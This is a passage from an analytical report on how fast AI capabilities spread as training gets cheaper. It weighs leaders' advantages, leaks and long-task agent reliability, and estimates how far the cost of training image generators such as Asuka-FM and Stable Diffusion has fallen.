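How much anyone can do in this period depends on its length. The previous section's rough range of two to seven years was for an individual training alone, and well-funded rivals need much less time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* puts the American lead over China at seven months, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model trails closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Seven months might be enough to fix a list of software flaws, but it is very little time to get every DNA manufacturer in the world to screen its orders.

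### Harms that a better model can't offset

A large lead helps defence only if better models can undo the harm that worse ones do, which may not be true of biological weapons. Pilz and colleagues accept this limit. They cite a review of military technologies which found that the balance between attack and defence varied greatly, with some weapons, such as missiles, probably favouring the attacker. Some AI capabilities may also favour the attacker. For those, the researchers recommend that governments watch for early signs and prepare restrictions, possibly including moratoria on particular areas of research.

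Models that nobody can control are a harder problem still. A leader can't safely use such a model for defence, and if it slows down to work on safety, less careful developers narrow its lead. The leading developers could agree to pause together, but Pilz and colleagues think this would probably work only while few actors can train such a model, and cheaper training keeps increasing that number.

This view is probably right that harms of this kind will appear first among the leaders, but the leaders' advantage will not contain them.

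### Capabilities that level off

Leaders also lose their advantage when there is little left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a company that spent a thousand times more on one today would gain almost nothing. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Cheaper training still helps smaller actors improve, so they can catch up with leaders who have already reached the ceiling. Fake faces may already be close to such a ceiling, since people in an experiment Puri cites did little better than chance at spotting them.

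A company's lead can shrink even if capability has no clear ceiling. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that diminishing returns will eventually leave companies with little advantage in capability, even if their compute grows exponentially faster than their rivals'.

A calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute removes a fifth of a model's avoidable error, and the individual's model starts with an avoidable error of 1. The company has a million times the compute, which is six tenfold increases, so its error is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, and the gap is 0.74. After one tenfold gain for both, the errors are 0.80 and 0.21, and the gap is 0.59, although the ratio of compute hasn't changed. After ten such gains, the individual's error is 0.11, so the gap can't exceed 0.11 however much the company spends.

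Gundlach and colleagues' result applies to predicting the next token in a fixed kind of text, and small differences in error can matter a lot elsewhere. Suppose one model makes a fatal mistake on 1% of the steps in a task and another on 0.1%. The first has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and the second has an even chance of finishing one of about 693. If both error rates fall tenfold, the difference between them shrinks from 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points, but the difference in the length of task they have an even chance of finishing grows from about 620 steps to about 6,200.

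*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which shares authors with the earlier paper, argues that the gap can shrink or widen depending on the metric. Followers probably catch up where the danger lies in answering a question correctly, but the leaders could keep pulling ahead where the danger, such as breaking into a well-defended network, takes a long series of correct actions.

Contests are another exception. Pilz and colleagues note that a trader with a tiny speed advantage can take most of the profit, and a small lead might matter as much to a defender who finds a software flaw a day before the attacker does.

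### Leaks and published models

Finally, leaders could lose their advantage if others obtained their methods or models. Leaders now disclose less about their methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect private methods to widen the gap, and to spread mainly through leaks, staff who change employers and independent rediscovery. If models become good enough to do research on chips and algorithms, leaders could also run more of these automated researchers than anyone else.

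The leaders would still be far ahead if their methods leaked. Suppose the company in the example has a secret method that makes its training five times as efficient. Its advantage over the individual is then 5 million to one. If the method leaks, the advantage falls back to 1 million to one, because the individual can train just as efficiently but still has only $1,000.

The usual counterexample is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose V3 model matched GPT-4, reportedly with a fraction of the training compute. But Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* calls it misleading to conclude that compute matters less. Followers do save money, though, because they don't have to repeat all the research that led to a method. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis puts DeepSeek's savings on research and development at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

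A leaked model is far more serious than a leaked method, because whoever has the parameters doesn't need a training budget. Pilz and colleagues say that publishing a model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, is irreversible, and they would prefer developers to give vetted researchers controlled access. They also expect competitors, states and perhaps major terrorist groups to try to steal the most capable models. One theft could immediately end the critical period for that model's capabilities, even if training a similar model still cost a billion dollars.

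## The view that image generators are the wrong systems to watch

The access and performance effects apply to any AI system that gets cheaper to train, so they don't show which systems a forecaster should watch. Sceptics argue that image generators are a poor choice. The forecasts that worry people most are about cyberattacks, biological weapons, automated AI research and long tasks done without supervision, and a program that only makes pictures can't do any of these.

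### What forecasters measure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, with guidance from over 100 experts. It lists image generators as one of six types of general-purpose AI. The others are language systems, video generators, robotics and navigation systems, predictors of the structure of biological molecules, and agents, which are models connected to tools such as a web browser so that they can carry out tasks on their own.

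Most of their evidence on the capabilities that sceptics have in mind comes from language models and agents. In a cybersecurity competition, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. OpenAI's o3, a language model, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Agents beat people at two-hour tasks in AI research engineering but lost to them at eight-hour ones. On software engineering tasks that take a person 30 minutes, agents succeeded about 80% of the time. These results date from 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved considerably since.

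Bengio and colleagues name compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs that drive progress at the frontier. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves two to six times a year, but they base this on a study of language models, so the estimate doesn't include the cost of training image generators. They do mention images as a possible source of training data if developers run short of text.

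A section on AI-generated content and criminal activity lists image generation as a risk, along with cloned voices and fake videos. Image generation comes up again under safeguards such as watermarks, hidden marks that identify a picture as AI-made.

Biology is a partial exception to the sceptics' argument, because some of the worrying tools are specialised models trained on biological data. According to one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, 23% of the best-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Such a tool, like AlphaFold, can take about as little compute to train as a small image generator. Cheap training therefore matters for biological risk, though a forecaster could track the cost of the biological tools directly.

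### How the largest vision and language models diverged

Epoch AI found that the largest vision models and the largest language models used similar amounts of training compute before 2020. Training compute then grew much faster for language models, which Epoch attributes to the success of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most leading AI models. The table uses Epoch's data to compare the largest model of each kind published by each of four dates.

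| Published by | Largest vision model | Largest language model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Noisy Student, 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | T5-11B, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 1.3 |
| Mid-2020 | Noisy Student, 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 12 |
| End of 2021 | ViT-G/14, 5.8 × 10²² FLOP | FLAN 137B, 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 34 |
| March 2023 | ViT-22B, 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 110 |

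Training compute grew about sevenfold over this period for the largest vision model and more than 600-fold for the largest language model. The last row counts GPT-4 only as a language model, although it can also interpret images and Epoch classes it as both language and vision. The largest language-only model by that date was Minerva, at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 14 times ViT-22B's total.

Standalone vision models never caught up. Developers instead built image abilities into large multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data. Bengio and colleagues' examples of image generators include Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's general-purpose models. When a company adds image abilities to a model it was going to train anyway, the cost of training a separate image generator is a poor guide to what the company spends or what its model can do.

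Epoch's vision series consists mostly of models that recognise images, which limits its use for this comparison, and it leaves out both Stable Diffusion and DALL-E. One of its few generators, an early diffusion model that generated images of bedrooms, took 7.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, not much more than *Asuka-FM*.

Another Epoch dataset covers generators better and has a similar pattern. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models it believed had taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Thirty were language or multimodal models, three were video generators (OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3), and none was an image generator. Epoch calls its judgement about the three video generators speculative. Stable Diffusion 3 reportedly took less than 10²³ FLOP, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a language model from the same year, took 3.8 × 10²⁵, at least 380 times as much. Recraft V3 ranked near the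 top of the image leaderboards even though its developer probably couldn't have afforded a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Developers can train image generators that make some of the best pictures available with far less compute than the largest language models use. The low cost of training a good image generator is therefore weak evidence about the cost of training a leading agent. But the gap in compute only measures how much developers chose to use for each kind of model. A method that halves the compute needed for one kind might still halve it for the other, and the vision model ViT-22B is a transformer, as the largest language models are.

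### Small flaws and long tasks

Sceptics can also point to a difference in how much error each kind of work tolerates. Suppose a picture contains 100 details and the generator gets each one right 99% of the time. On average one detail is wrong, perhaps a misshapen finger, and for most purposes the picture is still usable. Now suppose an agent has to take 100 actions in a row, also gets each one right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake. Its chance of finishing is

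0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An image generator can produce an acceptable picture with 99% reliability, but an agent that gets each action right 99% of the time will fail a 100-action task almost two times in three if any single error ruins the task. To finish 99% of the time, it would have to get each action right 99.99% of the time.

Someone making pictures can also ask for several and keep the best. Even if only 37% were usable, the chance of getting at least one usable picture in four tries would be about 84%. Repetition also helps an agent if failures are harmless and easy to notice, as when a program fails a test. It helps less with a break-in, where one clumsy attempt can alert the defenders.

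Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to results from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, based on the time a person needs for it. Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of that time fitted the results fairly well. In his model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour ones. Tasks that an agent can complete 99% of the time are only about a seventieth as long as those it can complete half the time. An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would therefore reach 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes.

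For forecasts, this would mean a delay between the first successes at a task and reliable performance. METR had estimated that the length of tasks that agents could complete doubled every seven months. Ord calculated that, at that rate, agents would need about four years to go from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length. If the length doubled every four months, they would need about two years.

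The constant failure rate is only an approximation. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the tasks agents could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time. Ord's model predicts that they would be about three times shorter. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's later conclusion that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

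Zhao argues that METR's curves of success against task length can't establish this, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the chance of failure is 0.1% per step in half of the tasks and 3% in the other half, and never changes within a task. An agent would then complete 48% of 100-step tasks. If every task had the same failure rate, it would complete about 23% of 200-step tasks, but here it completes 41%, because nearly all its successes are on the easier tasks. A researcher who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that the agent made fewer errors later in a task.

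Zhao tried to separate the two explanations by comparing how often agents succeeded once with how often they succeeded twice on the same task. For five leading models in METR's earlier data, the results were evidence against a constant or falling failure rate, but only under assumptions that can't be checked with the data. In the later data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors at each step as a useful starting model that nobody has confirmed as a law.

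Correcting mistakes could also change the result a great deal. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) notes that language models' accuracy isn't constant from step to step and that they may correct their own errors. If the agent in the example corrected half of its mistakes, its chance of finishing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 61%, and if it corrected nine in ten, to about 90%.

The reliability argument is therefore a good reason to expect pictures and long tasks to behave differently, but it has no measured link to training cost. It could even make cheaper training more important for agents, because a tenfold cut in errors at each step lets them complete tasks about ten times as long. The same cut would reduce the average number of flaws in a picture with 100 details from one to 0.1, a change few viewers would notice. *LEAD* (2026) adds that larger models are more accurate at single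 steps but don't automatically stop errors from compounding, so extra compute may need to come with better ways of dividing up a task.

### Why image generators might still be useful

People who study image generators can reply that these systems are easier to measure. Rodrigo González and colleagues report the FLOP, hours and dollars behind *Asuka-FM*, so other researchers can check how much each change saved. Such checks are much harder for the leading language models. Epoch identified 33 large models and describes its compute estimates as high-precision for only nine of them.

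However, some language models are also open. Llama 3.1-405B is among the nine because Meta published its size and the amount of training data. A forecaster who wants detailed training records could use open language models and stay closer to the systems that matter. Precise FLOP records also aren't enough, because the quality of image generators is hard to compare. Epoch found no standard benchmarks for leading image and video models and had to rely on measures such as which pictures users preferred.

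A better reason to watch image generators is that they spread early, with thousands of models in circulation by 2023. Bengio and colleagues cite a database showing that monthly reports of incidents involving AI-generated content have risen significantly since 2021. This period offers some evidence of how well a society adapts once a capability is cheap.

So far that evidence isn't encouraging. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people recognised from 10.7% to only 21.6%. In another, detection tools did about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual test sets. These results are relevant to forecasts that count on using the time before a dangerous capability spreads, whatever kind of model has it. However, defending a computer network is a different task from spotting a fake.

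### Abuse that needs only a picture

Sceptics also have to account for the harm image generators already do. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had made fake intimate images of them without their consent. In the UK, 15% of adults reported seeing pornographic deepfakes. Women and girls are the main targets, and schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps on their classmates. Better detection won't solve this, because a sexual image of a child is harmful even if everyone knows it is fake. There are few reliable figures on how common such abuse is, partly because victims are often reluctant to report it.

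Image-based abuse would be hard to dismiss as outside the scope of AI safety. When Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 review to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, they dropped topics such as bias and copyright but kept image-based abuse.

A sceptic could reasonably limit the claim to forecasts of catastrophe, and add that people who abuse image generators use models that others have released. Cheap training could still weaken one safeguard. Bengio and colleagues describe removing sexual content from the training data as an increasingly effective way to make abusive images harder to produce. This works only while models are trained by developers who filter their data. Someone who can afford to train a generator from scratch can also choose the data. How much this adds to the harm depends on how easily that person can already download a model trained on unfiltered data.

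## How far the cost has fallen at equal quality

All three views assume that image generators have become much cheaper to train. Stable Diffusion's first version took 150,000 hours on A100 chips in 2022, according to its model card, and *Asuka-FM* took 161 hours on an RTX 4090 in 2026. But *Asuka-FM* is a small model with some obvious weaknesses, so not all of that difference reflects a fall in cost at equal quality.

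### What developers have reported

The figures from before 2022 are rough. Rombach and colleagues give a range of 150 to 1,000 V100-days (3,600 to 24,000 GPU-hours) for training the strongest pixel-based models. Some early models could draw only one kind of scene. For example, the bedroom generator in Epoch AI's data took slightly more compute to train than *Asuka-FM*, which can follow open-ended prompts.

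Several small groups have since trained generators for less than $2,000. Rodrigo González and colleagues cite a model from *Stretching Each Dollar* (Sehwag, Kong and colleagues, 2025) that cost $1,890 to train over 2.6 days on eight H100s. In *Home-made Diffusion Model from Scratch to Hatch* (2025), Yeh puts the cost of training a model called HDM at $535 to $620 on four RTX 5090s, which are consumer cards. Yeh trained it on about 7.6 million anime-style illustrations.

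*HobbyLM* (Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan, 2026) reports a cost of about $300 for HobbyLM-Image, which produces 1,024-pixel images. *MiniDog* (Esmailizadeh, Leng and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller model that draws 20 breeds of dog. Its main training run took 55 minutes on four RTX 3090s, which would cost about $1.20 at the RTX 4090's rental rate.

Other developers still spend far more. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter model in *i1* on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, and published the model, data and code. *Z-Image* (2025), by a team at Alibaba, describes a 6-billion-parameter model that took 314,000 GPU-hours to train on H800s, data-centre chips similar to the H100.

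| Year | Model | Hardware | GPU-hours | FLOP | Cost | Pixels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Strongest pixel-based diffusion models | V100 | 3,600–24,000 | – | – | – | – |
| 2022 | Stable Diffusion v1 | 256 A100s | 150,000 | 5 × 10²²* | $150,000–600,000* | 512 | – |
| 2025 | *Stretching Each Dollar* | 8 H100s | 500 | – | $1,890 | – | FID 12.7 |
| 2025 | Yeh's HDM | 4 RTX 5090s | – | – | $535–620 | 1,024 | – |
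| 2025 | *Z-Image* | H800s | 314,000 | 3 × 10²³* | $628,000 | varied | GenEval 0.84 |
| 2026 | Zeng and colleagues' i1 | TPU v5p-128 | 45,000–91,000* | – | $190,000–380,000* | 1,024 | GenEval 0.84 |
| 2026 | Ganesan and colleagues' HobbyLM-Image | B200 | – | – | $300 | 1,024 | – |
| 2026 | Esmailizadeh and colleagues' MiniDog | 4 RTX 3090s | 3.7 | 3 × 10¹⁷* | $1.20* | 256 | FID 8.32 |
| 2026 | Rodrigo González and colleagues' *Asuka-FM* | 1 RTX 4090 | 161 | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ | $53.20 | 512 | GenEval 0.609 |

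An asterisk marks an estimate calculated from the reported hardware, hours or model size, with assumed speeds or prices.

The cheap models do different things, so their costs don't show how far the price of a single product has fallen. MiniDog has a better FID score than the $1,890 model (8.32 against 12.7, where lower is better), but it can draw only dogs. Esmailizadeh and colleagues scored it by comparing its pictures with the same 26,000 dog photographs they had trained it on. They don't claim to have built a general model, and they agree that a comprehensive one still takes heavy compute.

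MiniDog shows how little compute it now takes to train an image generator on a narrow subject. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, around 1/290 of the compute used to train the early model that drew bedrooms. Nobody has compared the quality of the dogs with that of the bedrooms, so this ratio is only a rough indication of progress.

### The *Asuka-FM* run

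The network in *Asuka-FM* has 206 million parameters. Rodrigo González and colleagues trained it on 625,000 images, 125,000 from each of five collections: complex scenes generated by another model, pairs of edited images, Midjourney pictures, stock photographs and images containing text. They trained it at 256 pixels and then at 512. At each resolution, they initially skipped some of the image tokens to save compute, then trained on all of them.

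| Step | Hours | Cost | EFLOP | GenEval afterwards | DPG-Bench afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the images at 256 pixels | 3.8 | $1.27 | – | – | – |
| Train at 256 pixels, skipping tokens | 47.0 | $15.51 | 23.74 | – | – |
| Train at 256 pixels, all tokens | 21.0 | $6.93 | 8.73 | 0.588 | 78.96 |
| Compress the images at 512 pixels | 8.4 | $2.78 | – | – | – |
| Train at 512 pixels, skipping tokens | 40.0 | $13.20 | 16.24 | 0.480 | 68.40 |
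| Train at 512 pixels, all tokens | 41.0 | $13.53 | 16.94 | 0.609 | 78.51 |
| Total | 161.2 | $53.20 | 65.65 | | |

The network processed about 84 million images in total, so it saw each picture roughly 135 times.

Training at 512 pixels cost more than half of the money, but the GenEval score rose by only 0.021 and the DPG-Bench score fell slightly. Neither test measures sharpness, so the scores don't reflect most of what the extra money bought. Anyone who needed only 256-pixel images could have stopped after spending $23.71.

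Skipping tokens at 512 pixels made the model significantly worse for a while. The share of images in which two objects each had the right colour fell from 42% to 16%. Training on all the tokens repaired the damage, and the DPG-Bench score recovered to 79.49 within 20,000 steps. The researchers kept training because the GenEval score was still improving, though this lowered the DPG-Bench score by about one point.

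The final GenEval score of 0.609 is an average of six very different results. *Asuka-FM* drew a single requested object correctly 95% of the time, two objects 81% of the time, and an object in the right colour 82% of the time. It drew two objects, each in its requested colour, 45% of the time. It produced the right number of objects only 35% of the time and placed one object correctly relative to another 28% of the time.

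FLUX.1 [dev], a 12-billion-parameter model from Black Forest Labs, scores 0.66 overall, which looks fairly close. But it counts correctly 79% of the time. It scores 20% for relative position, even worse than *Asuka-FM*.

Rodrigo González and colleagues acknowledge that models with billions of parameters remain better at complex crowd scenes and rare subjects. Their own model also can't reliably write more than one word in a picture.

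### Errors in the comparison with other models

The 2022 model card for Stable Diffusion v1 predates GenEval (2023) and DPG-Bench (2024), so it has no scores for either. Rodrigo González and colleagues compare *Asuka-FM* with SDXL, a much larger 2023 successor to Stable Diffusion v1. They report that SDXL scored 0.406 on GenEval and 72.40 on DPG-Bench, both lower than *Asuka-FM*'s scores. If these figures are right, *Asuka-FM* probably also follows prompts better than the original Stable Diffusion.

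Anyone who wants to rely on SDXL's score of 0.406 should trace it to the original test or run the test again. The researchers credit it only to a group of four earlier papers, and they leave SDXL's results blank in all six GenEval categories. One of the four papers, *i1*, doesn't include SDXL in its main comparison of models. However, SDXL's true score would have to be more than 0.2 higher to reverse the order of the two models.

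The row for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has a similar problem. Its six category results average 0.675, but the listed total is 0.62. The total and the breakdown may come from different versions of the model.

Some of the costs also don't match the hourly rates in the same table. PixelGen-XXL took 1,152 hours on H800s at a stated $1.50 an hour, which comes to $1,728, but the table lists $2,880. Looped-DiT took 576 hours on H100s at $2.89 an hour, which comes to $1,665, but the table lists $2,016. With the recalculated costs, *Asuka-FM* was a little over 30 times cheaper than either of them, instead of 54 and 38 times cheaper, respectively.

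For the largest models, the table understates the cost instead. At the stated rate, FLUX.1's more than 100,000 H100-hours should cost more than $289,000, but the table lists $175,000. The hours are also only a lower bound, and the table lists the training time as "weeks".

The cost and GenEval score listed for MiniT2I, one of the rivals, come from different versions of the model. The $2,016 cost is for a version with 260 million parameters that took three days to train. The score of 0.883 is for a version with 910 million parameters that took 27 days on the same number of H100s, or about $15,000 at the stated rate.

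None of this changes the cost of *Asuka-FM* itself, since 161.2 hours at $0.33 an hour comes to $53.20. But readers shouldn't accept the paper's cost advantage over any particular rival without checking it.

### The annual rate of decline

An A100 has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second for the kind of arithmetic used in training. If Stable Diffusion's developers achieved 30% of that speed, their run took

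150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

This is about 770 times *Asuka-FM*'s total. Roughly 4.25 years separate the release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 from the *Asuka-FM* paper in November 2026, so the annual rate is

770^(1/4.25) ≈ 4.8

The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of about 4.8 a year, if the two models are equally good. The 30% is an assumption, but changing it makes little difference. The annual factor would be 4.3 at 20% and 5.4 at 50%.

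To repeat the calculation in dollars, suppose an A100 cost $4 an hour to rent in 2022 and costs $1 now. Both are round numbers chosen for illustration, though the $1 at least falls between the hourly prices that Rodrigo González and colleagues list for the weaker A40 ($0.40) and the stronger H100 ($2.89).

| Measure | Stable Diffusion v1 | *Asuka-FM* | Total fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
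| FLOP | 5 × 10²² | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ | 770× | 4.8× |
| Dollars, A100 at $1 an hour | $150,000 | $53.20 | 2,800× | 6.5× |
| Dollars, A100 at $4 an hour | $600,000 | $53.20 | 11,300× | 9.0× |

The $4 figure compares what each group would have paid at the time. The $1 figure is based on repeating the 2022 run today, so it excludes the fall in rental prices between the two dates.

Even at $1 an hour, the dollar cost fell more than the FLOP did, for two reasons. *Asuka-FM* averaged about 68% of its card's rated speed over the whole job, about 2.3 times the 30% assumed for Stable Diffusion. Its RTX 4090 also offers about 1.6 times as much rated speed per dollar as an A100 at $1 an hour. Multiplying the 770-fold fall in FLOP by 2.3 and 1.6 gives a roughly 2,800-fold fall in cost, and the assumed fourfold fall in the rental price brings that to about 11,300-fold.

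The 4.8 rate is the better estimate of how much less computing the job takes. The 9.0 rate includes a one-off saving from switching to a consumer card, which isn't available to a developer who needs thousands of linked data-centre chips.

Even the rate of 4.8× a year assumes that the two models are equally good. If *Asuka-FM* would need ten times as much training compute to match everything Stable Diffusion v1 could do, the fall in FLOP would be 77-fold, or 2.8× a year. If *Asuka-FM* is better, and half its compute would have been enough to match Stable Diffusion v1, the rate would be about 5.6× a year. The uncertainty about quality therefore matters more than the uncertainty about how fast the A100s ran.

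### Why the comparison isn't like for like

*Asuka-FM* was trained on far fewer subjects than a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. It is hard to tell from the usual tests whether this made it worse. Zeng and colleagues trained one version of their model on 88 million different images and another on 1.1 million, for the same number of steps. The version trained on fewer images scored only slightly lower on DPG-Bench (84.71 versus 85.56) and on two other tests.

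Zeng and colleagues conclude that repeating images does little harm if they come from a diverse set of collections, which is encouraging for small budgets. But the tests might include too few unusual subjects to reveal what the smaller collection left out, which a user would notice when requesting a particular bird or a little-known building.

Network size matters for similar reasons. *Asuka-FM* has about 1/13 as many parameters as SDXL and 1/58 as many as FLUX.1, so it has less room to store what unusual things look like.

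The scores are also weak evidence of which pictures people would prefer. Zeng and colleagues tested i1 mainly with automatic benchmarks of prompt-following, and it came close to leading models such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image, but they describe its pictures as "noticeably inferior in overall visual quality". Since an expensive model can nearly match the leaders' scores and still produce worse-looking pictures, *Asuka-FM*'s higher score doesn't show that its pictures look better than SDXL's.

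HobbyLM-Image also has faults that a test may miss. Ganesan and colleagues didn't calculate FID or GenEval for it, but they report that single objects and scenes are recognisable and well lit. Fine structure, such as the parts of a bicycle, is often wrong, and people and hands come out soft.

Developers can also train for a benchmark. Several cheap models got part of their GenEval scores from fine-tuning on BLIP3o-60K, a set of images and prompts that resemble the test. Zeng and colleagues say earlier research found that this fine-tuning significantly raised GenEval scores but not other scores. They report their own GenEval results only for completeness.

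A comparison on four tests shows the effect clearly. PRISM-Bench measures prompt-following and visual appeal, and LongText-Bench measures whether a model can write long text correctly in an image. Most of the figures below come from Zeng and colleagues, who took some of them from other papers.

| Model | GenEval | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench | LongText-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asuka-FM* | 0.609 | 78.51 | – | – |
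| DeCo | 0.86 | 81.4 | 53.1 | 0.003 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.62 | 84.08 | 61.9 | 0.322 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.66 | 83.84 | 65.1 | 0.607 |
| i1 | 0.84 | 86.73 | 70.1 | 0.922 |
| Z-Image | 0.84 | 88.14 | 74.2 | 0.935 |

Looped-DiT, which cost about $1,700 to train, beats Alibaba's $600,000-plus Z-Image on GenEval by 0.874 to 0.84 and comes within about a point of it on DPG-Bench. But those two scores don't measure everything that matters. DeCo, a 1.1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same BLIP3o-60K data as Looped-DiT, has the highest GenEval score in this comparison, yet it can hardly render text and has the lowest PRISM-Bench score.

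To their credit, Rodrigo González and colleagues didn't fine-tune *Asuka-FM* on BLIP3o-60K, so its score of 0.609 is probably a fairer measure of its ability than its small rivals' higher scores are of theirs.

### The cost of experiments and failed runs

The published costs mostly cover one successful run. Ganesan and colleagues are unusual in also reporting what their other experiments cost. The runs that led to the final version of HobbyLM-Image cost about $300, and the total including all experiments was about $445. Early versions reproduced stock-photo watermarks. New training data removed the watermarks but made objects look melted, which took more training to correct.

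The experiments for i1 used more compute than training the final model. Zeng and colleagues ran over 300 experiments, which took more than 700,000 TPU-hours in total. The final run took at most about 91,000 TPU-hours, although on a different generation of chip.

*Asuka-FM*'s $53.20 also excludes the preliminary tests and a second version of the model, which produces pixels directly without a separate decoder. That version cost another $25.04 and scored lower on both tests.

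The same is probably true of Stable Diffusion's 150,000 hours, so these omissions may not distort the annual rate much. They matter more to the budget of a newcomer, who can skip most of the experiments only by following a published recipe.

### What stronger models cost

Zeng and colleagues report that the final i1 run took 708 hours on a TPU v5p-128 machine. The usual cost estimate of about $380,000 comes from Rodrigo González and colleagues, who assume 128 chips at $4.20 an hour each. If the 128 in the name counts processor cores, with two on each chip, the machine has 64 chips and the estimate falls to about $190,000. Zeng and colleagues got most of their computing from a Google research programme, so they may not have paid either amount.

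*Z-Image* gives a clearer breakdown of its training. Training at low resolution took 147,500 H800-hours, a second stage covering several resolutions and image editing took 142,500, and the final refinement took 24,000. The total of 314,000 hours would cost $628,000 at the assumed $2 an hour, or $471,000 at the $1.50 that Rodrigo González and colleagues use for the same chip. Part of that cost was for teaching the model to edit images, which *Asuka-FM* can't do.

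The difference in compute is just as large. Z-Image took about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming an H800 can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, like an H100, and ran at 30% of that speed. This is roughly 5,000 times *Asuka-FM*'s total and more than three times the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models, so training a good image generator can still take enough compute to draw regulators' attention.

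Alibaba presents Z-Image, which cost $628,000 to train, as proof that developers can build a top model cheaply. That may be true by the company's standards, since it says leading models often take orders of magnitude more resources. But Z-Image cost almost 12,000 times as much as *Asuka-FM*, and slightly more than Stable Diffusion v1 would have cost at $4 per GPU-hour.

### Which levels of quality became cheap

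The cost of training a leading open-weight image generator therefore doesn't seem to have fallen much since 2022, if it has fallen at all. Developers have spent similar sums and got much better pictures, some with long passages of readable text, which is an example of the performance effect.

Falling costs have also widened access, but at a lower level of quality. A hobbyist can now train a generator for one narrow subject for a few dollars, or, for about $50, one that draws common objects at 512 pixels and usually gets one or two of them right. Training a generator that makes larger pictures costs a few hundred dollars, but HobbyLM-Image's pictures have visible faults and HDM produces only one style.

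The cost of training a model that handles counting, long text and fine detail reliably across a wide range of subjects has not fallen in the same way. Some small models in the comparison match the leading models on GenEval, but none of them also does well on LongText-Bench. The cheapest model that does well on both is i1, which cost at least $190,000 to train.

A fall of 4.8× a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for the cost of training a model to follow basic prompts. If *Asuka-FM* is much worse than Stable Diffusion in other respects, 2.8× is a sensible lower estimate. Neither rate can be assumed to hold for the best image generators, because nobody has yet shown that a model as good as Z-Image can be trained from scratch on a home computer. Anyone can, however, download Z-Image and run a fast version of it on a consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

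## Where the savings came from

If Stable Diffusion v1 and *Asuka-FM* are equally good, the compute needed to train an image generator of that quality fell about 770-fold between them. Some of the reduction came from new training methods, which a leading developer could also use on its next model. Some came from ready-made components and data that larger developers had already paid for, which mainly help later developers.

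### Compressing the images

The networks in most recent image generators are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of tokens. For a forward pass through one layer, Rodrigo González and colleagues count

FLOP ≈ 2ND(2D + N + 4F)

N is the number of tokens, and D and F describe the width of the network (768 and 2,048 in *Asuka-FM*). The N inside the brackets comes from attention, the operation that compares every token with every other.

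*Asuka-FM*'s autoencoder turns a 512-by-512-pixel image into a 64-by-64 grid, which the network groups into 2-by-2 patches to make 1,024 tokens. Grouping the original pixels the same way would make 65,536 tokens, 64 times as many, and by the formula each layer would take 448 times as many FLOP.

The saving comes from using fewer grid positions, even if each position holds more numbers. The latent in *Asuka-FM* has 131,072 numbers, a sixth as many as the original image, while Stable Diffusion's encoder kept only a 48th.

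Larger patches also reduce the token count. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels give the same 1,024 tokens without an autoencoder, and Rodrigo González and colleagues used them for the version of their model that produces pixels directly. That version scored 0.568 on GenEval, compared with 0.609 for the original, even though its training started from the finished original. The 448-fold saving is therefore relative to a pixel-based model with small patches, and the advantage over one with large patches is much smaller.

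Compression helps explain why Stable Diffusion was cheaper to train than the pixel-based models before it. It explains little of the fall in training costs since 2022, because Stable Diffusion and *Asuka-FM* both use it.

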